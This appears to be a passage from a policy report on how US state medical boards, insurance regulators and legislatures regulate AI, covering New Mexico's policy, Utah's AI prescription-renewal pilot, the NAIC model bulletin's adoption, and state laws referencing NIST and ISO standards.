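The New Mexico Medical Board (2024) issued an AI policy on November 8, 2024, less than seven months after the delegates' vote, and revised it in August 2025. The revised policy lists the FSMB's policy among its references, along with AMA and federal documents. It shares the FSMB's four ethical principles and its view of AI as an aid to the doctor's judgment, but the details differ.

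| Subject | FSMB, 2024 | New Mexico, as revised in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Telling patients about AI | Doctors should | Doctors must |
| Patient's consent to its use | Doctors should get it | No mention |
| Explaining why the doctor followed or rejected the AI | Doctors should be ready to | No mention |
| Understanding the tool | Its design, training data and outputs | A "basic understanding" of AI |
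| Which tools doctors may use | Boards do not regulate tools | Tools must meet at least one of three criteria |
| Continuing education on AI | Doctors should take courses regularly | Strongly encouraged |
| Penalties | Boards must keep their power to discipline | From a letter of concern to loss of license |

New Mexico's version is stricter than the FSMB's about telling patients and looser on most other points, much as Florida's lawyers kept only some of New York's cloud advice. Its three criteria for tools are not in the FSMB's text. A tool must meet at least one of them: it has clearance or another authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), it is software that only supports a practitioner's decision, or it clearly discloses its intended use, limits, training data and known biases. The list is less strict than it looks because much medical software meets the second criterion.

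The policy's most unusual section warns that "violations of this policy" may lead to investigation and discipline, including fines and suspension, under the state's medical practice act, which lets the board punish unprofessional conduct. A doctor charged only with breaking the policy could argue, as Teladoc successfully did in Texas, that the board had made a rule without following the required procedure. New Mexico's courts might reject that argument, but the board would be safer charging the doctor with violating the act itself.

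### Why medical boards have moved more slowly than state bars

Few other boards seem to have gone as far. In a talk to other regulators, *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026*, Sherman (2026), who works for the FSMB but was giving a personal view, reported on a review of public minutes from 63 medical and osteopathic boards. AI had been on the agenda of 24 of them since 2023, but an agenda item is much less than a policy, and Sherman judged that most boards were only at the stage of awareness. Sherman singled out New Mexico, which also has a standing AI subcommittee, and three others: West Virginia had a new committee, North Dakota had bought an AI tool for its own investigations, and Utah was overseeing a pilot. Washington's medical commission was drafting a policy that only human beings can hold a license.

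That leaves one board with a finished policy on how doctors should use AI and another with a draft on licensing, compared with at least 20 jurisdictions that have some official or professional document for lawyers. Sherman's list was a set of examples, so other boards may have issued statements too, but medical boards have probably still produced fewer. Several states advised lawyers before the ABA did, whereas the FSMB issued its guidance for doctors first and few boards have followed.

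A lack of interest among doctors does not explain the difference. In a national survey that Sherman cited, 81% of physicians used AI in 2026, more than double the share in 2023.

Institutional differences explain more of it. An ethics committee exists to answer lawyers' questions, so it can produce an opinion whenever someone asks, while a medical board spends most of its time on licenses and complaints. The FSMB's AI policy was also harder to adopt than its telemedicine model. The FSMB told boards to develop guidelines but gave them no template, so even a board that fully agreed with the policy had to write its own.

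Lawyers' AI mistakes are also easier to see than doctors'. When a chatbot invents a case, the other side looks it up and a judge publishes an order about it. An AI error in a medical chart may never come to light, and if it does, privacy law keeps most of the details confidential. Other bodies also already oversee parts of medical AI. The FDA reviews some of the software as medical devices, hospitals choose which tools their doctors get, and the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, introduced an AI certification in June 2026. Medical boards may also have become cautious after federal advice on opioid doses became fixed limits.

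A board could reasonably conclude that it had nothing to add, because the FSMB's main point was that doctors' existing duties still apply. That conclusion is harder to justify for AI that works without a doctor.

### What the 2024 policy left out

Sherman sorted medical AI into three groups. Administrative tools schedule visits and transcribe conversations. Decision support tools make a suggestion, and a clinician decides. Autonomous tools act, for example by ordering a test or renewing a prescription, without a person reviewing each step.

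The 2024 policy handles the first two well. It mentions twice that AI systems are becoming "more autonomous", and it advises boards to examine how their state defines the practice of medicine so that they can keep overseeing those who provide care, "human or otherwise". It goes little further. According to Payne, Kristi Kung, a healthcare lawyer at DLA Piper, wondered in 2024 whether "human or otherwise" meant states would start to license AI.

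The omission matters because the policy holds the doctor who uses the tool accountable. If a patient deals directly with software, there may be no such doctor, and a board that can discipline only its licensees has nobody to discipline. The committee could have foreseen the problem, since the FDA had cleared its first autonomous AI, IDx-DR, in 2018, six years before the vote.

Other laws can apply to some of these products. Pennsylvania sued Character.AI in May 2026 to stop its chatbots from posing as licensed clinicians, and Sherman noted that test bots had invented Pennsylvania license numbers on request. But a chatbot that falsely claims to have a license is an easier case than a program that renews prescriptions with a state's permission.

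### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah has a program of the second kind. In 2024, its legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can temporarily waive particular state requirements so that companies can test AI, an arrangement often called a regulatory sandbox. The office signed an agreement with the company Doctronic in October 2025 and announced it on January 6, 2026, according to Open Minds' *Draft Agreement Between The Utah Office Of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*. State and federal law do not technically allow AI to handle prescriptions, but Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that Utah had waived the requirements and that the FDA had signaled it did not plan to intervene.

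Suppose a Utah patient is about to run out of a blood pressure drug that the pilot covers. Instead of calling a clinic, the patient answers questions from Doctronic's AI about side effects and allergies. The AI also checks the existing prescription and looks for interactions with other drugs. It may then recommend a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. The agreement bars it from starting a new drug, changing the treatment or handling controlled substances, and it must pass unusual cases to a doctor.

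The doctor's role shrinks over the three phases of Utah's pilot of Doctronic's AI prescription renewals. In the first phase, a doctor approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In the second, a doctor reviews each renewal soon after the AI issues it. In the third, doctors check only a random sample. The state must find each phase safe before the next begins. The pilot was still in its first phase in the summer of 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

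The state's medical board learned of the agreement only after the system was live. On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the AI office to suspend the program immediately, in a letter that 11 of the board's 14 members signed. The members argued that a refill is a clinical decision because someone has to adjust the dose, watch for side effects and notice when a drug has stopped working. Patients who keep refilling without these checks, they wrote, may stay on the wrong treatment for years.

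The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the directors of the AI office and the licensing division wrote that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. They promised to share data with the board and involve it in later decisions. They added in a footnote that the board should have acted in a public meeting, and they reminded its members that its role is advisory. The board's letter therefore had no more force in Utah than an ethics opinion.

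### The evidence so far

The first argument for the pilot is that it could save clinics work, since renewals take up a large share of their administrative time. A patient who can't get a renewal may also stop taking the drug. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in an update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, feedback that patients could use the service at any hour and in several languages. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Where Doctronic's doctors disagreed with the AI, the company's analysis rated the risk no higher than minor to moderate.

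Later figures were also encouraging. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and sent the other 28% to a doctor, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*. In *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical board, the office reported that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other and that the AI tended to be too cautious.

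These results are weaker evidence than they look. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. If they saw the AI's recommendation before deciding, they may sometimes have gone along with it. The AI also screens out difficult cases, so some of the agreement comes from the remaining cases being easier. Most importantly, a doctor checked every renewal in the first phase, so the results can show whether the AI's recommendations are sensible but not what happens to patients when nobody checks until later.

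The office has acknowledged some of this. It reported that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits and that an outside team had found weaknesses by deliberately trying to misuse the system. It has since begun an independent evaluation, removed one drug from the list, tightened the requirements on health records and continuity of care, and had the terms and conditions changed to clarify who is liable.

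The health records dispute shows how much depends on what the AI is compared with. A doctor with the full record may notice an overdue blood test that the patient doesn't mention. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) weighs that advantage against the information doctors actually have when they renew prescriptions. The board's letter compares the AI with a careful reassessment at every refill. That is a good standard, but if many real renewals fall short of it, the AI could too without leaving patients worse off.

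A safe result in phase three would still leave open who is responsible for harm. If the AI renews a drug that is harming a patient, and no doctor sampled that case, the FSMB's 2024 policy does not identify a responsible physician. It could be the doctor who first prescribed the drug, the one who supervises Doctronic's system, or nobody. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (Mello, 2026) examined the pilot in its first months. Critics have since cited its concern that some AI vendors protect themselves by contract while patients struggle to get the records they would need. Utah later listed Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law professor, as a member of its healthcare AI advisory group.

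On June 18 the Utah board discussed the pilot with the AI office, outside researchers and two FSMB staff members, Mark Staz and Frank Meyers, who had both worked on the 2024 policy. According to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026), Staz told the board that the FSMB's guidance treats AI as a tool that assists a provider and that the federation had written nothing on autonomous AI. James Sutton, a physician assistant on the board, said the state had started by asking how to do this when it should have asked whether to. Mark Sendak, one of the researchers, thought the sandbox helped strike a regulatory balance, though he also sits on the state's advisory group.

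The members discussed forming a work group. The AI office asked the board to help evaluate about 40 proposals for new pilots, which suggests that the pilots will go beyond prescription renewals.

### The search for a new national standard

The FSMB formed a workgroup on AI in 2026. According to *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup*, the group is to produce a report with recommendations or model guidelines for boards, with particular emphasis on AI that works with little or no direct physician supervision. It is also to examine sandboxes and services that sell AI care directly to patients. On Sherman's timeline, the report would reach the delegates in April 2027, three years after the first policy and more than a year after Utah announced its pilot.

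The delegates did adopt three other reports in May 2026, according to the FSMB, including one on the oversight of clinical decision making and one on trends in prescribing and dispensing. Chaudhry, the FSMB's chief executive, described the subject of the first report's workgroup as the pressure that corporate owners, insurers and paperwork put on doctors' decisions. That pressure matters for AI too, since a doctor whose employer wants quick approvals may not review much, but the report did not provide the standard that Utah's board lacked.

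Other groups moved sooner. The AMA distinguished AI as a tool from the practice of medicine, and by the summer of 2026 its policy was that AI cannot hold a physician's license (AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?*). In October it released a framework under which AI agents can be given clinical authority only on the basis of evidence, as Bruce (2026) reported for Becker's Hospital Review. Doctors have an obvious stake in the licensing question, but that does not make their safety arguments wrong. In a June letter, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internists, urged Utah's board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

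On July 30, Public Citizen (2026) and ten other organizations, including unions and patient advocates, asked the FSMB to push boards to oppose AI prescription renewals until someone had reviewed their legality and safety. They worried that human review would become a rubber stamp, and noted that much of the published evidence came from simulations or from the companies. Under their letter's five principles, a licensed clinician should meaningfully review each decision, boards should require proof of that review, patients should know when AI is involved, companies should keep records that investigators can use, and boards should work with federal regulators. They cited a paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine* by Sara Gerke and colleagues that criticized the pilot. Gerke was one of the two outside experts on the committee that wrote the FSMB's 2024 policy.

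The five principles would allow the first phase of Utah's pilot, in which a doctor approves each renewal, if the reviews are genuine and the records are good, but they would rule out the third phase. The disagreement is mostly about whether a doctor must see every case, so good results from the first phase will not settle it.

*Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI* (Landi, 2026) reported on December 8 that the FSMB was recommending physician-level standards for AI that delivers medical services, such as diagnosing a condition or renewing a prescription.

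This time the federation has rivals. The *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026), from the Cicero Institute, a think tank, would have states create a separate Board of Autonomous Medical Practice with technologists among its members. It would also forbid regulations that protect the economic interests of human practitioners, as Teladoc said the Texas rule did. Utah's AI office has asked the state's medical board to consider something similar to a license for AI, with FDA-evaluated training followed by a monitored "digital residency". Washington's draft policy would rule that out.

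The sandboxes are spreading faster than any of these texts. As of June 2026, four states had enacted sandboxes for healthcare AI and seven more had bills pending, according to Sherman, and a national coalition was preparing bills for 2027. The four states are Delaware, Kansas, Utah and Texas, where the legislature had already overruled the medical board on telemedicine. Sandbox laws let a state waive its own rules, so even if a board adopts the FSMB's new standards, another agency could exempt the company the board wants to regulate.

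## The insurance regulators' model bulletin, state by state

On December 4, 2023, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) adopted a model bulletin on AI that a state could issue almost unchanged, something the medical boards' federation had not written. Two years later, 24 states and the District of Columbia had issued a version of it. The NAIC keeps a dated list of adoptions, so the bulletin's spread is much easier to measure than that of the lawyers' opinions.

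### What the bulletin contains

The NAIC's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers* (2023) is a form letter from a commissioner to every insurer licensed in the state. It begins with a reminder that decisions made with AI must comply with existing law. It then lists five older NAIC model laws, on unfair trade practices, claims settlement, corporate governance, property and casualty rates, and examinations of insurers' conduct. Each has a blank beside it where the commissioner fills in the state's own version.

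Suppose a home insurer buys software that grades roofs from aerial photographs, and uses the grades to set prices and refuse renewals. Under the bulletin, the insurer should have a written program for the responsible use of AI, run by senior managers who answer to the board. The program should cover the software from purchase to retirement, with stricter controls where a mistake could hurt customers more, and provide for telling affected customers that the insurer uses AI. The insurer may base the program on the voluntary framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

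The insurer should also check the vendor's data and software and, "where appropriate and available", get contract terms that let it audit the vendor and require the vendor to cooperate with regulators. Those terms are not always available. *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation* (Cole, Fier and Marzen, 2026) reviews the NAIC's surveys of insurers. About 16% of homeowners insurers in 2023 and 12% of health insurers in 2025 were using outside data or models under contracts that limited what regulators could see.

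Finally, the insurer should keep records for examiners, who may ask for the program, the policies behind it and details of any particular model. They may request information even if the insurer has no written program.

A department could not penalize the insurer only for ignoring the bulletin. It would have to show, for example, that the roof grades led to unfairly discriminatory rates. But the department has statutory power to examine insurers, and a company with no record of testing the software would have trouble defending it. The bulletin adds procedures but no new prohibitions, since its definition of an "adverse consumer outcome" covers only decisions that already violate insurance standards.

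*Regulators adopt AI bulletin for insurers after final debate over 'bias'* (Hilton, 2023) describes a committee meeting three days before the final vote, where regulators were still debating the word "bias." Lindsey Klarkowski, of a trade association for mutual insurers, objected that the word would create a standard with no basis in the laws the bulletin interprets. Birny Birnbaum, a consumer advocate, proposed "unfair discrimination" instead. Iowa's commissioner, Doug Ommen, suggested deleting the word because regulators did not agree on what it meant. The committee kept "bias" without defining it. Iowa abstained, but issued the bulletin 11 months later.

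Klarkowski had a point, because a commissioner who adds new duties by bulletin risks facing the same argument that defeated the Texas Medical Board's letter to Teladoc, which a court treated as a rule adopted without the required procedure. The drafters reduced that risk by only encouraging insurers to test for bias, but this made the bulletin vaguer. Cole and colleagues suggested adding recommended testing schedules, baseline tests for fairness and accuracy, and sample wording for customer notices.

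### How quickly the states adopted it

The dates in this table come from the list in NAIC (2026), which is current to May 1, 2026.

| Period | New adopters | Total |
|---|---|---|
| February–April 2024 | Alaska, New Hampshire, Nevada, Connecticut, Vermont, Illinois, Rhode Island, Pennsylvania, Kentucky, Maryland, Washington | 11 |
| May–August 2024 | District of Columbia, Nebraska, Virginia, Arkansas, Michigan, West Virginia | 17 |
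| September–December 2024 | Iowa, Oklahoma, Massachusetts, North Carolina | 21 |
| January–March 2025 | Delaware, New Jersey, Wisconsin | 24 |
| April–December 2025 | Hawaii | 25 |
| January 1–May 1, 2026 | None | 25 |

The model bulletin spread fastest in its first three months, whereas policies that spread because states watch one another usually start slowly and then speed up. Many of the early adopters were probably acting on a draft they knew from NAIC meetings rather than on a neighbor's experience. Maryland, whose commissioner had moderated the debate over "bias", issued the bulletin in April 2024.

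There may still be some regional influence. Cole and colleagues found that nine of the 15 jurisdictions that adopted the bulletin in the first half of 2024 were on the East Coast, while seven southern states, including Florida and Georgia, had not adopted it. They counted Delaware and New Jersey among the early group, but the NAIC dates both adoptions to February 2025. Without those two, the count is seven of 13, a weaker pattern.

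The states counted as having adopted the model bulletin also differ in the form and content of what they issued. Washington issued a technical assistance advisory, Virginia an administrative letter and Hawaii a commissioner's memorandum. The Connecticut Insurance Department (2024) said its bulletin "aligns" the state with the NAIC's model, but according to the law firm Day Pitney (2024), Connecticut added an annual certification that the model does not require. The NAIC notes that its map does not indicate whether a state's text contains every element of the model.

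### Half the states, but not half the market

California, Colorado, New York and Texas appear separately on the list because they have their own texts. Texas (2020), California (2022) and Colorado (2023) wrote theirs before the model bulletin existed. New York issued a circular letter in July 2024. Florida is not on the list.

These absences matter because the states differ so much in size. The 25 adopters are 49% of the 51 jurisdictions but had only 37% of the country's population in the 2020 census. The four largest states, California, Texas, Florida and New York, had a third of the population, and none of them has adopted the bulletin. Insurance premiums would be a better measure of the market, since people in some states buy more coverage or pay more for it. Using premiums could change the adopters' share by several points, but probably wouldn't raise it to half while the four largest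 states are missing.

About 66% of Americans live in states where the insurance regulator has either adopted the model bulletin or issued its own text that the NAIC considers relevant to AI.

Neither count measures the bulletin's effect on national companies. An insurer licensed in 40 states will receive the bulletin from many of them and would probably find one company-wide program easier to manage than separate ones. State Farm, Allstate and Liberty Mutual, among the largest home and auto insurers, are all based in adopting states, so their customers in Florida may benefit from programs written with Illinois or Massachusetts in mind.

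There is less evidence that insurers have written these programs. In August 2026, more than two years after the first states issued the bulletin, Ommen asked Edin Imsirovic, an analyst at the credit rating agency AM Best, whether written AI procedures were becoming common. Imsirovic replied that most of what he learned came from conversations and he had not seen much documentation. The answer he heard most consistently was that a human is in the loop, according to the minutes in NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026). AM Best has no formal process for collecting this information, so his answer is only an impression.

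### Colorado's binding regulation

Colorado adopted Regulation 10-1-1 in September 2023, before the NAIC had finished its bulletin. The regulation is separate from the state's general AI statute. It applies when insurers use "external consumer data" (information that supplements or replaces traditional underwriting factors) or algorithms and predictive models that use it. For example, it would apply to a life insurer that judged applicants by their shopping habits as well as their medical history.

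| Subject | NAIC bulletin | Colorado's regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | None of its own | Binding |
| Who must follow it | No one, though it addresses all licensed insurers | Life insurers since November 2023; auto and health insurers since October 2025 |
| Technology | Any AI that makes or supports regulated decisions | External consumer data, algorithms and predictive models |
| Written controls | Expected | Required |
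| Racial discrimination | Encourages testing for bias and unfair discrimination | Insurers must determine whether it occurs and correct it |
| Outside vendors | Due diligence, with audit rights where available | Insurer is ultimately responsible |

A life insurer in Colorado that never checks whether its data leads to unfair racial discrimination has broken a rule, even if no customer has complained. In a state with only the bulletin, the insurance department would usually need to find a violation of some other law before it could act against the insurer.

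The regulation also does not cover home insurers, so it would not reach the company that grades roofs. Colorado took two years to extend the regulation beyond life insurance, while a single bulletin covers every kind of insurer and every stage of the business.

### The argument over a model law

Regulators who wanted to impose new duties on insurers needed a model law. On September 29, 2025, the NAIC's AI working group discussed whether to write one. The NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2025) records only a discussion of "next steps", but Hilton's *Regulators split as NAIC group weighs AI rules for insurers* (2025) describes two camps of regulators.

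Michael Conway, Colorado's commissioner, wanted to move ahead with a model law or regulation. He warned that if the commissioners did not act, other state or federal bodies would. Ommen thought it might be premature. He argued that regulators needed to know what companies were doing before deciding on new law, and that the bulletin and a planned tool for evaluating insurers' AI would show them.

Peter Kochenburger, a law professor who represents consumers at the NAIC, answered that people could call any work on AI premature "indefinitely" because the technology changes so quickly. He thought consumers lacked rights over how insurers use AI in underwriting and claims. Consumer advocates were also disappointed that the bulletin left out parts of the NAIC's 2020 AI principles on discrimination.

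Kochenburger's objection is a good argument against waiting for AI to settle down, but a weaker one against Ommen's narrower plan to collect specific information from insurers first. Once regulators have that information, though, that plan gives them less reason to delay.

Conway's warning already had some support. In 2024, California's legislature had passed a law allowing only a licensed physician or other qualified health professional to decide that care is not medically necessary. The National Council of Insurance Legislators, a group of state lawmakers, was working on its own model act, based on a bill that had failed in Florida. The act would require a qualified person to make every decision to deny all or part of a claim, after checking any AI output for accuracy. Insurers would have to keep records of those decisions.

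Several insurance trade associations opposed the legislators' draft. Like Ommen, they called it premature. They also called it "one-size-fits-all" and argued that it ignored the differences between types of AI and between lines of insurance.

Requiring a person to decide may not always improve decisions. In August 2026 Florida's insurance commissioner, Michael Yaworsky, told colleagues about a health insurer whose nearly automated claims process gave more accurate results than its usual one. Most people he discussed it with still wanted substantial human involvement, according to NAIC's *Innovation, Cybersecurity, and Technology (H) Committee* (2026). Utah's medical board and its AI office disagreed over a similar choice.

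### From bulletin to questionnaire

For now, the NAIC has followed Ommen's approach. The minutes of its August 2026 AI meetings describe work on the evaluation tool and vendor oversight, but not on a general AI model law.

The tool, now called the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, is a set of optional questionnaires for examiners. An insurer may have to count its AI systems by area of business, describe its written program and its high-risk models, and list the data those models use. The NAIC has widened the pilot to machine learning, according to Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning*. The August draft has separate columns for generalized linear models, a standard statistical method. Insurers use it, for example, to estimate how a driver's age affects the chance of an accident.

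Trade groups heavily criticized the tool at a December 2025 meeting, before the pilot began (Hilton, *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*). Industry representatives were particularly worried about the confidentiality of data shared outside formal examinations (Hilton 2026, *NAIC regulators debate the scope of AI guardrails*). Some pilot states did use the questionnaire outside such examinations. The draft provides confidentiality only to the extent that each state's law does.

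Consumer advocates worried instead about cases the AI cannot handle. Eric Ellsworth of Consumers' Checkbook wanted insurers to have a clear process for returning those cases to a person. Otherwise, he said, customers face a "nobody's home problem".

Twelve states have taken part in the pilot since March. Four of them (California, Colorado, Florida and Louisiana) have not adopted the bulletin. Yaworsky chairs the NAIC committee that oversees the project. The 12 states had about 34% of the country's population in 2020, nearly as much as all 25 adopters combined.

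The questionnaire could therefore spread the bulletin's ideas to states that never issued it. The drafters took definitions from the bulletin where they could, and one question is whether the company has "adopted a written AIS Program", the bulletin's term for its AI controls. They added that such questions create no new requirements and that each state may remove them. But a Florida insurer that receives the question has a practical reason to write a program, even though Florida has not told insurers to have one.

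The NAIC is also trying to address the weakness in the bulletin's advice on vendors, which depends on what each insurer can negotiate. Alston Privacy (2026) described a proposed registry of companies that supply AI models and data to insurers, which would let regulators see what those companies provide. The current draft, which covers pricing and underwriting in property and casualty insurance, drew 11 comment letters. Some commenters objected that vendors would have to certify compliance they cannot control, and others doubted that registration would be voluntary if insurers faced restrictions on using unregistered products.

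In August the NAIC hoped to adopt both the questionnaire and the vendor framework at its fall meeting. Connecticut, the fourth state to issue the bulletin, has since proposed going further. *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (Rodriguez, 2026) reported on December 4 that the state's insurers would also need ways to halt unauthorized actions by AI. The 2023 bulletin encourages testing but does not mention halting such actions.

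## How voluntary AI standards enter state statutes

The insurance regulators' bulletin lets companies base their AI programs on the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the federal standards agency. The bulletin cannot make the framework binding, but a legislature can by referring to it in a statute. Colorado, Montana, Texas, California and New York have passed laws that refer to outside AI standards, by name or in general terms. Colorado's law came first and relied on the standards most heavily, but the state replaced it before companies had to comply.

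### What the standards contain

NIST's framework divides the work of managing AI risks into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Suppose a Denver law firm with 200 employees uses software to rank job applicants. To govern the software, the firm would write a policy and put someone in charge. To map the risks, it would work out whom the rankings might harm, such as older applicants. It would then measure the problem by comparing how the software ranks older and younger people, and manage it by fixing the software or dropping it. The framework sets no passing score, so the firm would have to decide how large a gap is acceptable. In July 2024 NIST added a Generative AI Profile, which adapts the framework to generative AI.

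ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organization manages AI. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its sister body for electrical technology published it in December 2023. It covers policies, assigned roles, risk assessments and internal audits. Unlike NIST's framework, it is designed for outside auditors to certify companies against. A certificate shows that the law firm has a process for managing its software, but not that the software ranks applicants fairly.

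Neither document binds a company unless a contract or law requires the company to follow it, although courts may also use them as evidence of reasonable care. ISO is a nongovernmental federation of national standards bodies and, like NIST, has no power to regulate companies that use AI.

### How five laws use the standards

A statute can require companies to follow a standard, give a defense to those that do, make them disclose how they use standards, or make them consider one.

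Colorado came closest to requiring companies to follow a voluntary AI standard. Its *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered "high-risk" AI systems, which make or substantially influence important decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and insurance. A company using one would have needed a risk management program that was "reasonable considering" NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or another recognized framework at least as strict as the act. Whether the program was reasonable would also have depended on the company's size, its AI systems and the sensitivity of its data. A law firm that skipped part of the framework, for example, could still have argued that its program was reasonable for its size. *Incentives or Obligations?*, Fryc's comparison of these laws for the Future of Privacy Forum, therefore slightly overstates the requirement when it describes it as mandating adherence.

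The same act contained an affirmative defense, which lets a defendant avoid liability by proving a stated fact. If the law firm's own review found that the software was illegally ranking older applicants lower, and the firm fixed the problem, it could defend itself against the state's attorney general by proving that it otherwise complied with NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, or with an accepted alternative.

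The drafters joined the two standards with "or" for the program but with "and" for the defense. A firm that followed only NIST's framework might therefore have had an adequate program but no defense. Proving compliance would also have been difficult, since NIST's framework has no pass mark or certificate. NYU's *Recently Enacted AI Law in Colorado* makes a similar point about how detailed the frameworks are, though it wrongly presents fixing the violation and following a framework as alternatives, when the act required both.

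Colorado's act also referred to the "latest version" of NIST's framework, so NIST could have changed what Colorado expected by revising the framework, without a vote by the state legislature. The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan called for removing references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework, while Colorado's act was mainly meant to prevent discrimination.

Texas has a narrower defense. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, which took effect in January 2026, bans, among other things, using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or encourage self-harm. A company that discovers its own violation through an internal review escapes liability if it "substantially complies" with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognized framework. A company that discovers the violation through testing, someone else's complaint or following a state agency's guidelines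 gets the same protection without using any framework. Fryc describes the defense as available to companies that comply with a framework, but compliance alone does not qualify a company for it.

The Texas defense may rarely matter. The attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, and companies usually know what they intended without an internal review.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is a disclosure law. It applies to developers of the most advanced "frontier" models, though most of its duties fall on those with more than $500 million in revenue. These large developers must publish a framework describing how they approach "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices", according to the California Legislature's summary. The law does not name NIST or ISO. The Governor of California (2025) described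 the duty more strongly, as explaining how the company "has incorporated" the standards. Under the legislature's wording, a company could arguably comply by explaining that it uses very few.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the condition that lawmakers amend it. The amended version, which followed in March 2026, closely tracks California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), and takes effect on January 1, 2027. The text published by the New York State Senate requires large developers to publish a framework describing "in detail" how they handle incorporating voluntary standards, and to comply with that framework. A developer that writes that it follows ISO/IEC 42001 may therefore become legally bound to do so, which gives it a reason to promise little.

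When AI controls any part of a critical infrastructure facility, Montana requires the company that deploys it to write a reasonable risk management policy that "considers" NIST's framework, ISO's standard or another recognized framework. The rule is in Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), which comes from SB 212. The company may write the policy after the system is running, and a plan prepared under federal requirements is enough. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* reports that legislators removed a requirement from the original bill that companies be able to disable the AI's control and return the facility to human control.

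| Law | Standards named | What the law does with them | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 24-205 | NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent | Measures a required program against them; offers a defense | Replaced before its main duties began |
| Texas HB 149 | NIST's Generative AI Profile or another framework | Helps a company that finds its own violation | In force |
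| California SB 53 | None | Large developers must disclose their approach to standards | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | None | Large developers must disclose in detail how they handle standards | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Montana SB 212 | NIST's framework, ISO's standard or another framework | Infrastructure companies must consider one | In force |

### How Colorado replaced its law

Colorado was the first state to write NIST's framework into a general AI law, and much of its text came from Connecticut. According to IAPP's *The Colorado AI Act*, a Connecticut bill had combined ideas from numerous state bills over the previous two years. Colorado legislators introduced their version on April 10, 2024, and passed it before their session ended four weeks later. The National Law Review reported that Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and urged lawmakers to "significantly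 improve" it before it took effect. Polis also asked for federal preemption, a national law that would override state ones. Connecticut's own bill had died after its governor threatened a veto, according to the Security Industry Association's *Misgivings Cloud First-in-Nation Colorado AI Law* (2024).

Colorado lawmakers failed to agree on amendments to the state's AI law in their 2025 session. Polis called a special session that August, but the same disputes continued, and legislators only postponed the law's effective date from February 1 to June 30, 2026. Polis then convened a work group of companies, consumer advocates, hospitals and school districts to negotiate a replacement, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026).

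Before the legislature could act on a replacement, Elon Musk's company xAI challenged Colorado's AI law in federal court on constitutional grounds. The court blocked enforcement on April 27, 2026. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) calls the order a temporary restraining order. Arnold & Porter call it a stay and explain that the court issued it because a new bill was likely to supersede the law, not because xAI had won its argument.

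Legislators introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 1 and passed it on May 12. Polis signed it two days later. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records final votes of 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House. The 2024 act had passed the House 41 to 22.

Under the new act, the law firm must notify applicants that it uses the ranking software. If the software materially influences a decision to reject someone, the firm must explain the software's role within 30 days. The applicant may also correct inaccurate personal data and, where commercially reasonable, have a person reconsider the decision. The firm no longer needs a risk management program or an impact assessment, and the act does not require it to check its software for bias. It is still liable under Colorado's existing discrimination laws if the rankings illegally discriminate.

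The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) retains no reference to NIST, ISO or any risk management framework. Fryc reports that the work group removed the standards from its proposal but, misleadingly, still lists Colorado at the end among the states with statutory requirements. The new act also drops the defense and relies instead on a 60-day period for fixing violations, a provision that generally expires in 2030. Complying with the act is no defense to breaking another law. The attorney general must adopt rules by January 1, 2027 and could mention a standard in them, but the act does not require it.

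The new act leaves most of the professional work of lawyers, doctors and insurers outside its main duties. This is a change for lawyers and doctors. The 2024 act covered decisions about legal services, which the new act omits. The 2024 act exempted hospitals and medical practices covered by federal health privacy law only for AI recommendations that were not high risk and that a provider had to act on. The new act mostly exempts them but requires them to give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies. Insurers subject to Colorado's separate statute on consumer data and algorithms automatically comply in their insurance business, as they would have under the 2024 act. All three groups must still follow the new act when they use AI to hire people.

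### The federal campaign against state AI laws

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that criticized state laws on algorithmic discrimination. It directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws and told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when federal law overrides them. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the administration needed the courts, Congress or an agency with authority. The Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit on April 24, 2026, and the court blocked enforcement three days later.

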